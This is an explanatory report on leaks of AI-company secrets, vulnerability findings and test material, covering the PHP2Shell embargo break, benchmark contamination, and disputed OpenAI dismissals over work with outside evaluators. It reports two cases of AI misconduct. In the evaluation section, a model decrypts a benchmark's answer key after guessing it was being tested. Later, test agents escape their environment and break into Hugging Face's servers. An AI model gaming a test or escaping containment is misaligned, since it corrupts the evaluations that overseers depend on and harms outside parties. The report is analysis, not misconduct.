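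Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it was introducing measures to prevent another. Roy Paz, a security researcher at LayerX, believed someone had bypassed the normal checks, but Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the checks failed to catch the file. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. Anthropic took that code down too, but any changes it made afterwards did not prevent a repeat.

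### Code sent to other companies' AI

Staff can also disclose code by asking an outside AI model for help with it. Samsung banned staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices in May 2023, after engineers pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. They were trying to finish a task, which fits with convenience, the most common motive in Verizon's figures for insider misuse.

The journalist Kylie Robison reported, in a post reproduced by IBTimes UK, that xAI's staff used Anthropic's models through Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, until Anthropic cut off their access in January 2026. A model has to receive code to work on it, so parts of xAI's code presumably passed through a rival's systems.

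xAI may have approved this, in which case its staff disclosed nothing without permission. Providers also often promise business customers not to train models on their data, and nobody has reported that Anthropic learned anything from xAI's code. The case mainly shows how strong the pull of convenience is. xAI's engineers had their employer's own models and seem to have preferred a competitor's for at least some of their work, so a ban with no equally good alternative would be hard to enforce.

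### Talk at parties

The best-known claim about careless talk comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the leading AI companies' most important secrets, with little vetting and few internal barriers, and that people talked about these secrets at parties in San Francisco. In his view, a foreign power could learn them by attending such a party, without an elaborate spying operation.

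Aschenbrenner had worked at one of these companies and moved in the circles he described, so his account deserves some weight. But he didn't describe any particular conversation, which would have been hard to do without revealing a secret. He was also arguing for much stricter security, which gave him a reason to choose vivid examples. OpenAI had dismissed him a few months earlier over an alleged leak, an accusation he disputes.

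Since then, people with access to these secrets have said more about their value than about how they leak. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code, and that people were probably trying to steal them. If he is right, an engineer could give one away in a casual conversation. This makes Aschenbrenner's claim more alarming, but it doesn't show that such conversations are common.

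The speed at which AI companies adopt each other's ideas is also weak evidence of casual disclosure. After OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, several competitors released similar models within months. Friends at different companies may have compared notes, but OpenAI's announcement had already shown that the approach worked, which may have been all a competent team needed. Researchers also change jobs and take what they know with them. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart by looking at the finished models.

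Two criminal cases concern theft and alleged covert recording rather than casual disclosure. In January 2026, a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets. A judge acquitted him of espionage in August, but the theft conviction stands while he appeals (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*; MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October 2026, the authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

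### Who describes the motive

Most of what outsiders know about motives in these incidents comes from someone with an interest in the answer.

| Incident | Who disclosed | Apparent motive | Basis for the motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | Unknown, probably someone with approved access | Perhaps a belief in open release | Guess from the views of a person who helped others download it |
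| Mistral's model, 2024 | A customer's employee | Enthusiasm | Mistral's chief executive |
| Ranking with Grok 3, 2025 | xAI engineer | Giving an opinion | The engineer |
| Leaks at Meta, 2025 | About 20 employees | Unknown | Meta gave none |
| xAI podcast, 2026 | xAI engineer | Describing his work | Inference from the interview |
| Draft about Mythos, 2026 | Anthropic staff | None, a mistake | Anthropic and outside specialists |
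| Claude Code source, 2026 | Anthropic staff | None, a mistake | Anthropic |
| Access to Mythos, 2026 | Contractor's worker and friends | Curiosity | An anonymous source in the group |

The mistakes are the easiest to classify, because nobody gains anything by leaking their employer's code to everyone at once, and the technical explanation can be checked against the files. The deliberate cases are harder to classify. None is a clear example of status-driven disclosure, although status may have played a part in the podcast and the Mistral leak. This is weak evidence about how common the motive is, since private boasts rarely become public.

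In nearly all of these cases, outsiders learned of the disclosure from users, security researchers, reporters or the person who made it. Even Meta was confirming a story that The Verge had already published. Companies have little reason to announce a leak that nobody else has noticed, because they would embarrass themselves and show competitors what to look for. They may know of many more incidents than the public does.

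Anthropic appears in the table three times, but that doesn't show it is the most careless developer. It distributes a popular tool through a public registry where anyone can inspect each update, and its warnings about Mythos attracted reporters. A developer that publishes less software or attracts less press could make the same mistakes without outsiders noticing.

Accounts of dismissals are usually one-sided. The public has De Kraker's version of his dispute with xAI but only Meta's version of its dismissals, and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* leads with the company's account of departures in autumn 2026. An employer and a dismissed employee can disagree about whether almost any disclosure was a harmful leak, and outsiders who haven't seen the disclosed material can't tell whether the company was protecting a secret or punishing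 someone for speaking.

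## Dangerous findings and test content: how early word spreads

A dangerous finding can be short enough to pass on in a sentence. In October 2026, word of two such findings, both flaws in PHP, got out a day before the fix. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites whose server language is known, and the flaws could let a stranger run commands on a web server. Audits that used AI models had shown how serious they were. None of the people who spread the word appears to have wanted to help attackers.

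### Ten weeks of silence

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer working for the Foundation, the non-profit that funds much of PHP's upkeep, first noticed one of the problems in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody knew how to attack it, the security team could not agree on a fix, and the work stalled for months. No leak from those two years has come to light, but a theoretical weakness with no known attack gives people little to talk about.

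In 2026 the Foundation got PHP into Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme, and the security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and another firm, Wiz, reported it on 24 August.

PHP's maintainers then put the findings under embargo, which the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), published that same month, recommends for the details of any flaw. In Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Dusch, an engineer who worked with the security team, explains why the embargo involved a large group. The project publishes source code, and most people install PHP from distributors such as Debian, Red Hat or the Docker Hub library of ready-made software images. Each distributor needed time to package the fix. Large cloud hosts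 needed warning, and firewall companies such as Cloudflare needed to write rules to protect sites that were slow to update. By the end, close to 100 vendors were working to the embargo.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the root cause |
| 27 August | PHP's security team opens a private advisory |
| 25 September | Developers propose a fix |
| 16 October | A researcher tells Chainguard, a software distributor, that something is coming in PHP |
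| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers circulate online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif posts a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix to everyone |
| 22 October | Original release date |

### Who broke the embargo

On 20 October a user of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, posted the two identification numbers and said that fixes for maximum-severity flaws were on the way. The user later apologised. In Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user says they wanted to alert people who update PHP on its regular four-week cycle, and that a contact had told them there was no embargo.

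If this is accurate, the user was probably not an insider. The contact either was one or had heard the news from one, and has not explained why they shared it. The post was well meant and was close to whistleblowing, since it warned people about a danger. But nobody was hiding the danger from those who could fix the problem, and readers had no fix to install.

The security firm watchTowr then confirmed publicly that the flaws were real. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) quotes the firm as saying "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday at 11am ET". The firm knew about the embargo and seems to have decided that the forum post had ended it. Its confirmation made the anonymous post credible, as a manual page did for a War Thunder player's claim. It also showed readers that the firm had been trusted with the information in advance, though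 there is no evidence that this was why it spoke.

Calif accidentally released a video of the firm's attack working against real targets. Calif deleted it, but copies were already spreading. The Foundation said the video sped up other people's attempts to build an attack, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

Chainguard's early release was deliberate, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, has defended it. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports his three reasons: his company had found the flaw with little effort, much was already public, and other vendors had reported attacks under way. He says that disclosure guidelines allow an early release once attacks begin, and that he offered the fixed software to everyone, not just paying customers. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that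 the reports described people probing for a way in, with no confirmed attack. The two also disagree about whether Chainguard told the group, and neither has said exactly who heard what and when.

Most elements of this dispute will recur in any embargo with an emergency exception. In its 20 October notice, PHP reserved the right to release early if details became public or attacks appeared. The notice left that decision to PHP's team, while Lorenc thought each holder could make it. Someone is always probing a popular program, as Barnes points out, so a holder who treats probing as proof of attack can end an embargo at any time. But a company that believes its users are under attack will find it hard to withhold a finished fix.

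### What the leak cost

TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that more than 30 UK government services went offline, along with Dutch, German, Belgian and French federal or national sites. Greig puts the total at hundreds of websites. Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026) reports that banks in Japan also took services offline as a precaution.

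Much of this would have happened anyway, because administrators had to update a very large number of servers at short notice whenever the news came out, and some would have shut their sites while they did it. The leak added about 23 hours in which attackers knew that the flaws existed and most users had no fix. Distributors also lost a day of preparation because PHP moved the release forward from 22 October. The team did not release the fix immediately on 20 October because distributors were still packaging it (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

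It is unclear whether anyone managed to attack a real site in those 23 hours. The Foundation's security team looked at the attack programs circulating that evening and found none that worked. The records of attempts also start at different times:

- Amazon logged attempts from 17 October, three days before the forum post, according to Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*.
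- The earliest suspicious request in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a study of decoy servers, came at 21:57 on 20 October, about seven hours after the leak.
- The first related activity in GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), which also uses decoys, dates from the morning of 21 October.

If Amazon is right, someone outside the embargo may have learned of the flaw early or found it independently. The requests could also have come from a member of the disclosure group testing the flaw, or from ordinary scanning that looked similar. OffSeq's decoys could not be broken into, so they recorded what visitors tried but not whether it would have worked. Greig found dozens of experts who said no attempt had succeeded by 23 October, and the security company Sophos withdrew a report of a successful attempt.

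Successful attacks came later. GreyNoise had counted more than 209,000 attempts by 28 October, and that day one attacker twice broke into its deliberately vulnerable servers. The same day, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls. By then the official fix had been public for a week, so anyone could compare it with the old code to see what had changed. These attacks are therefore poor evidence of harm from the leak, although an extra day of preparation might have helped some victims. More than a month later, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the reaction had been justified or excessive.

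The leak also spread bad advice. Daubois, a member of PHP's security team, found that the public was right that the flaws were severe but wrong about most of the details. Posts gave the flaws a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2, and a list of affected versions included PHP 6, which was never released. The most repeated remedy, switching off one setting, helped with only one of the two flaws, so an administrator who followed it could have wrongly thought the server was safe. None of the articles he read included the advisory's first recommendation for the other flaw.

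People also posted fake demonstrations. Dusch told Barnes that several attacks shown in social media screenshots worked only against specially modified software. The maintainers could have corrected all this on the first day, but a full correction would have meant publishing the advisory, which they were still trying to keep private.

### Why the bare fact was enough

The first post gave no technical details. The maintainers' guide protects "the details" of a flaw, and by that standard almost nothing had leaked by the afternoon of 20 October. Yet Clint Gibler, who leads cyber research at OpenAI, wrote in his newsletter that people everywhere immediately began looking for the flaw and trying to build an attack. His group had predicted this but still found it "pretty crazy to observe in real time".

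The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described how true information can cause harm in *Information Hazards* (2011). He distinguished hazardous data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, from hazardous ideas, which can do damage without any details because a capable person can work them out. Drawing attention to something can also be hazardous, even if the facts are already public. So can demonstrating that something is possible, since it shows others that the effort can succeed. The forum post showed attackers that there was something to find and where to look.

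AI models make such a hint more useful. By Lorenc's account, one of the original researchers told Chainguard on 16 October only that something was coming in PHP. That night the company found the same flaw using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt to look for serious weaknesses. It received the full details the next day and confirmed that some of its findings matched. In 2024 a professional audit had led a core developer to the first signs of the problem, but nobody found a practical way to exploit it.

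This account has weaknesses. Lorenc was defending an early release, and his defence looks better if the flaw was easy to find. Chainguard's staff are specialists, and OpenAI and Wiz found the flaw without a hint, so the model might have found it without one too. The crowd that started hunting on 20 October had about a day and, as far as the Foundation could tell, produced no working attack before the release. A hint seems to have been enough for a well-equipped company overnight, but not for most people. Embargoes therefore depend increasingly on keeping the subject secret as well as the details, and the subject is much easier to let slip.

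With close to 100 vendors involved, even a small chance of a slip at each one adds up. The number was hard to reduce because each vendor had a part in protecting users, but the news could have travelled differently. The forum user says they were told that no embargo existed, so the restriction was either lost or wrongly denied along the way. A written advisory can show its release date at the top of every page, while someone who mentions the subject in a chat has to remember to add the date, and each retelling is another chance to leave it out. Someone who tells a friend "something big is coming in PHP" may not feel that they have disclosed anything.

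Staff also have to keep track of more embargoes at once. Lorenc says that Chainguard has dealt with hundreds of such disclosures a day for three months. An employee with hundreds of secrets needs a system to track their disclosure dates. AI developers are often the source of these secrets because their models find the flaws, and their engineers will know about many dangerous findings in software that their company neither makes nor repairs.

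### What a leaked test costs

Evaluations also lose value when people talk about them, but the damage is slower. A flaw stops being dangerous once users have installed the fix, but no update can remove a leaked test question from the copies people have already made.

The best-known effect is contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks, had accidentally ended up in the model's training data. The BIG-bench files contained a unique marker string so that developers could filter them out. OpenAI rightly left the BIG-bench results out of its report, but a test that many researchers had worked on could no longer measure that model.

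In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether models had memorised a popular public maths test. They wrote about a thousand new problems in the same style and gave both sets to the same models. Some families of models did several percentage points worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models did about as well on both. Making questions public therefore does not always ruin a test, but it takes a second, private set to tell which scores to trust.

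Both of these tests were public from the start. A leak from a private test could be worse, because the people relying on the score would not know to doubt it. If the test measures dangerous capabilities, a leak could make the score too high or too low. A model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is. But if a developer has the questions and trains its model to fail or refuse them, the model looks safer than it is and still helps with slightly different requests. The second error is more serious, and it can happen by accident if the questions end up in a set of safety training examples.

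Answer keys can leak even when a test's creators try to protect them. BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of how well models find obscure facts online, has encrypted answers, but the code for decrypting them is public. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, found the code and decrypted the answers. In other cases the model came across answers that researchers had printed in their papers. Those researchers were presumably illustrating their methods and did not expect a model to read the answers during the test.

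Biology tests pose a different problem because the questions themselves can be hazardous. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists answered about 22% correctly, even on questions chosen to match their specialities. A good answer key is therefore a collection of rare practical advice checked by experts, and someone trying to grow a dangerous virus might learn more from it than from any model's score on the test.

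Results can also point attackers to weak safeguards. If a tester mentions over dinner that a particular model gives in after a few polite repetitions, the listener has a hint much like the one Chainguard received and can try it that evening. The UK's AI Safety Institute dealt with this in a May 2024 report on five models by identifying them by colour instead of name. The report said that all five remained highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get around their safeguards. This informed governments and the public about the problem while giving attackers little that they could not have guessed.

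How long such a result needs to stay secret depends on who can fix the weakness. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards without waiting for outside vendors, and the embargo can then end. If the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, so the embargo has no natural end date and it is much harder to ask anyone to keep the secret.

### Who may see the questions

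There are several ways to limit leaks of restricted test questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of visual reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI, separates public puzzles from two hidden sets. It uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models that run on their developers' servers, which means the developers receive the questions and could in principle keep them. It reserves the fully private set for competition entries that run without an internet connection. Götting and colleagues have not published their full set of questions, but they share it with AI developers on request.

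FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows the risk of relying on informal rules. After OpenAI announced a record score on it in December 2024, many of the mathematicians who had written problems learned that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that it was keeping back a further set that OpenAI had not seen. It also admitted that it should have been more open with its contributors. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders could not check, and a spoken promise can fail to reach colleagues as easily as the PHP embargo did.

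Under any of these rules, a question-writer can still describe a favourite question to a friend, and good questions are interesting to talk about. Leaking one question matters little in a test of thousands but more in a test of 322, particularly if the question is about how to rescue a failing virus culture.

### The case for publishing

Secrecy can also hinder safety research. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) complained in *The WMDP Benchmark* that private evaluations of hazardous knowledge prevented other researchers from working on ways to reduce the risk. They removed the most sensitive material and published more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that test knowledge close to the dangerous kind. This is a compromise, since a model could know the neighbouring facts without the dangerous ones, but it let anyone try out methods for removing such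 knowledge from a model.

Publication also exposes mistakes. In 2025 the research lab FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a large public test written by experts, and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. Outsiders could check the answers only because they had the questions and the answer key. An error in a private biology test could persist for years, and a developer might release or hold back a model because of it.

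The PHP case similarly suggests that an embargo without an end date protects people who are slow to act as well as users. A small team knew of a weakness for two years but could not agree on a repair, a delay the Foundation has called "a structural failure". The team acted urgently only after outsiders showed it a working attack. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, attributes the trouble to long-standing technical debt. Publishing the weakness in 2024 would have been reckless with no fix available, but a deadline for publication might have forced a decision.

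The arguments for openness mostly concern methods, overall scores and the fact that a developer ran a test. A developer can often publish these while withholding individual questions, answers and the exact weakness of a named model, which are the main concerns of the arguments for secrecy. The choice is harder when the main finding is itself dangerous to disclose, such as that a named model has just begun to help novices with virology. The public has a strong claim to know this, but a single disclosure is enough to inform an attacker.

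## Disputed disclosures: outside evaluators and whistleblowing

A developer that wants outsiders to check its models has to let staff share confidential information with them. The company may later decide that an employee shared too much and call the disclosure a leak, even though the employee considers it part of the job. Counting such cases alongside boasts at parties would accept the employer's account without examining the dispute.

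### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. METR is a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact there. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Korbak; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

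OpenAI said its own investigation had confirmed that three employees it had fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). Some of this involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. A week later the company called it a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company released a memo in which a research leader told staff that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

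Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They say they followed the working norms of the time, and they explain each case separately.

Korbak says in his defence that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was writing the rules while the work went on, and that he tried to follow them. He also says METR needed close contact to trust what it was told. According to Korbak, OpenAI told him only verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and gave no details of what he had said or when.

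Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

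By Wang's account, she disclosed nothing. She had permission to read an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but found that it had not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes. If her account is complete, OpenAI dismissed her for an access failure she had already reported, and other staff will hesitate to admit similar accidents. But OpenAI says each of the dismissed employees broke the rules repeatedly, so the email may not be the only reason for her dismissal.

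None of the three claims to have been a whistleblower in the usual sense. Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He argues that the company had authorised the conversations, in which case nobody made an improper disclosure or needs a whistleblower's protection.

### What outsiders cannot tell

OpenAI has not said what information the three dismissed researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports only that the company found "a pattern of misconduct". METR declined to comment on the dismissals. The researchers deny being the source of a September article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, and say the article damaged their work. They mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

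The company may have good reasons for saying so little. Describing the information could disclose it again, and employers rarely discuss former staff in detail. The three have reputations to protect and have told the public only what they choose to.

Both accounts could be largely true. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers appeal to norms, meaning what people at the company actually did. Staff can follow a norm and break a rule at the same time, as the airmen at Otis did when they followed colleagues through secured doors. A general policy on confidential information could also have been clear but given Korbak little help with a kind of investigation OpenAI had never run before.

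A second possible explanation is that the same sentence can be both safety information and a trade secret. Korbak had worked on why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. METR would reasonably want to know why, but a full answer could reveal how OpenAI trains those models, an algorithmic insight that rivals would like to have. Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents, but he had to judge for himself which details were sensitive. Benjamin De Kraker made the same kind of judgement at xAI, and his employer disagreed.

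Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, takes the dismissals as proof that companies cannot be trusted to oversee themselves. He works to help AI whistleblowers, so he was unlikely to side with OpenAI. But part of his point holds even if OpenAI is right about the facts, because the company ran the investigation, decided the outcome and announced it, and no outsider has been able to check any of it.

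### New terms for outside assessors

On 12 September, before the dismissals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to employees'. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to justify backing out. OpenAI did not back out, but its 16 November announcement was narrower than the promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations whose staff will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

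Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one contract. Transluce's staff get six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves each person beforehand and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, but OpenAI's board-level safety committee receives the complete report. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

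Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms most relevant to Korbak's case, which cover conversations with employees. Apollo can publish something it learned from these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

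OpenAI also keeps a list of staff Apollo may talk to. If someone not on the list approaches the assessors, OpenAI has to be brought in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that it expects to deepen the access, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

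A list like this compartmentalizes contact with the assessors. An employee on it knows that talking to Apollo is allowed, and a slip in conversation is less likely to reach the public because nothing said informally goes straight into a report. If such terms had covered METR's investigation, Korbak and OpenAI would have had less to argue about. But an employee who is worried about something the company would prefer to keep quiet cannot raise it privately with the assessors, so for that person the arrangement is little better than having no outside channel.

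OpenAI has not presented the contracts as a response to the dismissals. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI tied them to commitments it made at the White House and did not mention Altman's pledge. The contracts only partly meet the letter's request for clear written rules on how employees may work with outside groups. They cover four organisations, and OpenAI has published no general rule for researchers who want advice from anyone else.

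### Aschenbrenner's document

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling very advanced AI. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI #8* that the details come from Aschenbrenner himself, who gave them in an interview that June with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

By his account, he wrote a paper on the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in the future and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had removed the sensitive parts first and that colleagues often asked outsiders for feedback in this way. When he asked what was confidential about it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He thought the company had already said this publicly.

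He also believed the document was not the real reason. Some months earlier he had sent board members a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and the company had formally warned him over it. OpenAI later told The New York Times that his concerns did not lead to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

His case closely resembles Balesni's. Each man said that he had removed sensitive material from a document before sharing it with outside safety specialists, and that this was normal at OpenAI. Each thought the company was punishing him for something else. OpenAI and its safety staff disagreed about this practice twice in two and a half years, which suggests that the company had not settled the rule after the first case or had not made its staff understand it. The repeated dispute is weaker evidence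 that either dismissal was a pretext, since a company that sincerely held a strict view of outside sharing would also have dismissed both men.

### From an open letter to legislation

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight (reported in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They also argued that until governments supervise these companies effectively, company staff are among the few people who can hold them to account (quoted in South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

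The letter asked companies to commit to four principles. They would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. They would support open criticism, and they would not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

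One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked losing nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and most of the dangers that worried the signatories were not illegal.

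Legislators have since tried to fill the gap. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, starting in August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Sayidali and colleagues were still writing about proposals in August 2026.

| | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
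|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as enacted | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's own channel or a public authority; the public, under conditions |
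| US federal bill, as introduced | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, the Justice Department or Congress |

SB 53 goes beyond ordinary law by covering dangers that are not illegal, but only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A tester who finds that a model can help novices with virology would be protected if she told the attorney general that her company was ignoring it. The engineer at the party would not be protected if she came across the same result and reported it, because judging such risks is not her job. A contractor's employee would not be protected either. The largest developers must also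 give covered staff an anonymous internal channel and report back monthly on what they have done about a concern.

The European rules protect more people but apply only to breaches of law. They allow someone to go public if an earlier report has led to no proper action within about three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Each country implements the directive through its own laws, so the details vary. The American bill is the only one of the three that names weak security as reportable, and it would have fitted Aschenbrenner's memo to the board well.

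None of the three lists an independent evaluator as someone staff may take a secret to. A researcher who tells METR something OpenAI has not authorised is therefore relying on the company's goodwill, regardless of METR's expertise. California's protections could also be short-lived. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Whether whistleblower clauses survived would depend on the draft's final wording.

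### Whether secrecy rules silence warnings

Critics of strict enforcement argue that it also affects people it was not aimed at. Staff cannot see the evidence behind a dismissal, so they guess what is prohibited and avoid anything close to it. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Sayidali and colleagues make the same argument about a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Employees can rarely prove retaliation in such cases, and their colleagues notice this.

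There is some reason to believe in a chilling effect at OpenAI. The supervisors at Otis kept quiet about Teixeira because they feared what security officials would do, and fear of an employer presumably affects AI researchers in the same way. But the size of the effect is unknown, because the letter gives no count of people who stayed silent and there is no record of them. Three weeks before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slowing AI development. A fair test of the chilling effect would be whether as many would sign one today.

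Strict rules can also cause the leaks they are meant to prevent. An employee with a serious worry and no safe way to raise it can keep quiet or go to a reporter, whose story reaches rivals and attackers as well as the public. Hess's whistle-blower leak starts in much this way. Companies can answer the critics and keep strict rules if they also provide clear, protected channels for raising concerns. A tester can then tell a regulator or board committee with the power to act what she found, without spreading the dangerous detail further. RAND lists whistleblower protection among its security measures for this sort of reason.

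The reply is persuasive for people who disclose out of concern. It doesn't address the engineer at the party, who can't win an argument by calling a confidential hotline, or someone like Teixeira. It also depends on people trusting the channel. If reports go to the executives whose decision is in question, a cautious employee will treat the channel as a trap. Under Apollo's terms, even the outside assessors have to involve OpenAI when an unlisted employee approaches them. Some staff might abuse protection by calling any leak a warning, so it matters how one distinguishes warnings from other leaks.

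### Telling the kinds apart

The most useful question for judging a disputed disclosure is who received the information and whether they could act on it. Reporters are harder to classify because they can make a company act by informing the public but cannot limit who reads the story.

Someone who wants a danger fixed needs to disclose only enough for the listener to understand and check it. For example, a tester can tell an official that a named model has crossed a threshold without handing over the prompts that made it do so. The EU directive similarly excuses a breach of confidentiality if the person had reasonable grounds to think the breach was necessary to reveal the wrongdoing.

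The purpose of a disclosure is the hardest part to judge, so it is safer to ask what the disclosure could have achieved. For example, an engineer who corrected a stranger at a party could not have made any model safer by doing so, however worried the engineer was.

Raising a concern internally before disclosing it is good evidence of sincerity, but not having done so proves little. People skip internal channels when they believe their report would reach the person responsible for the problem, or when the danger seems too urgent to wait.

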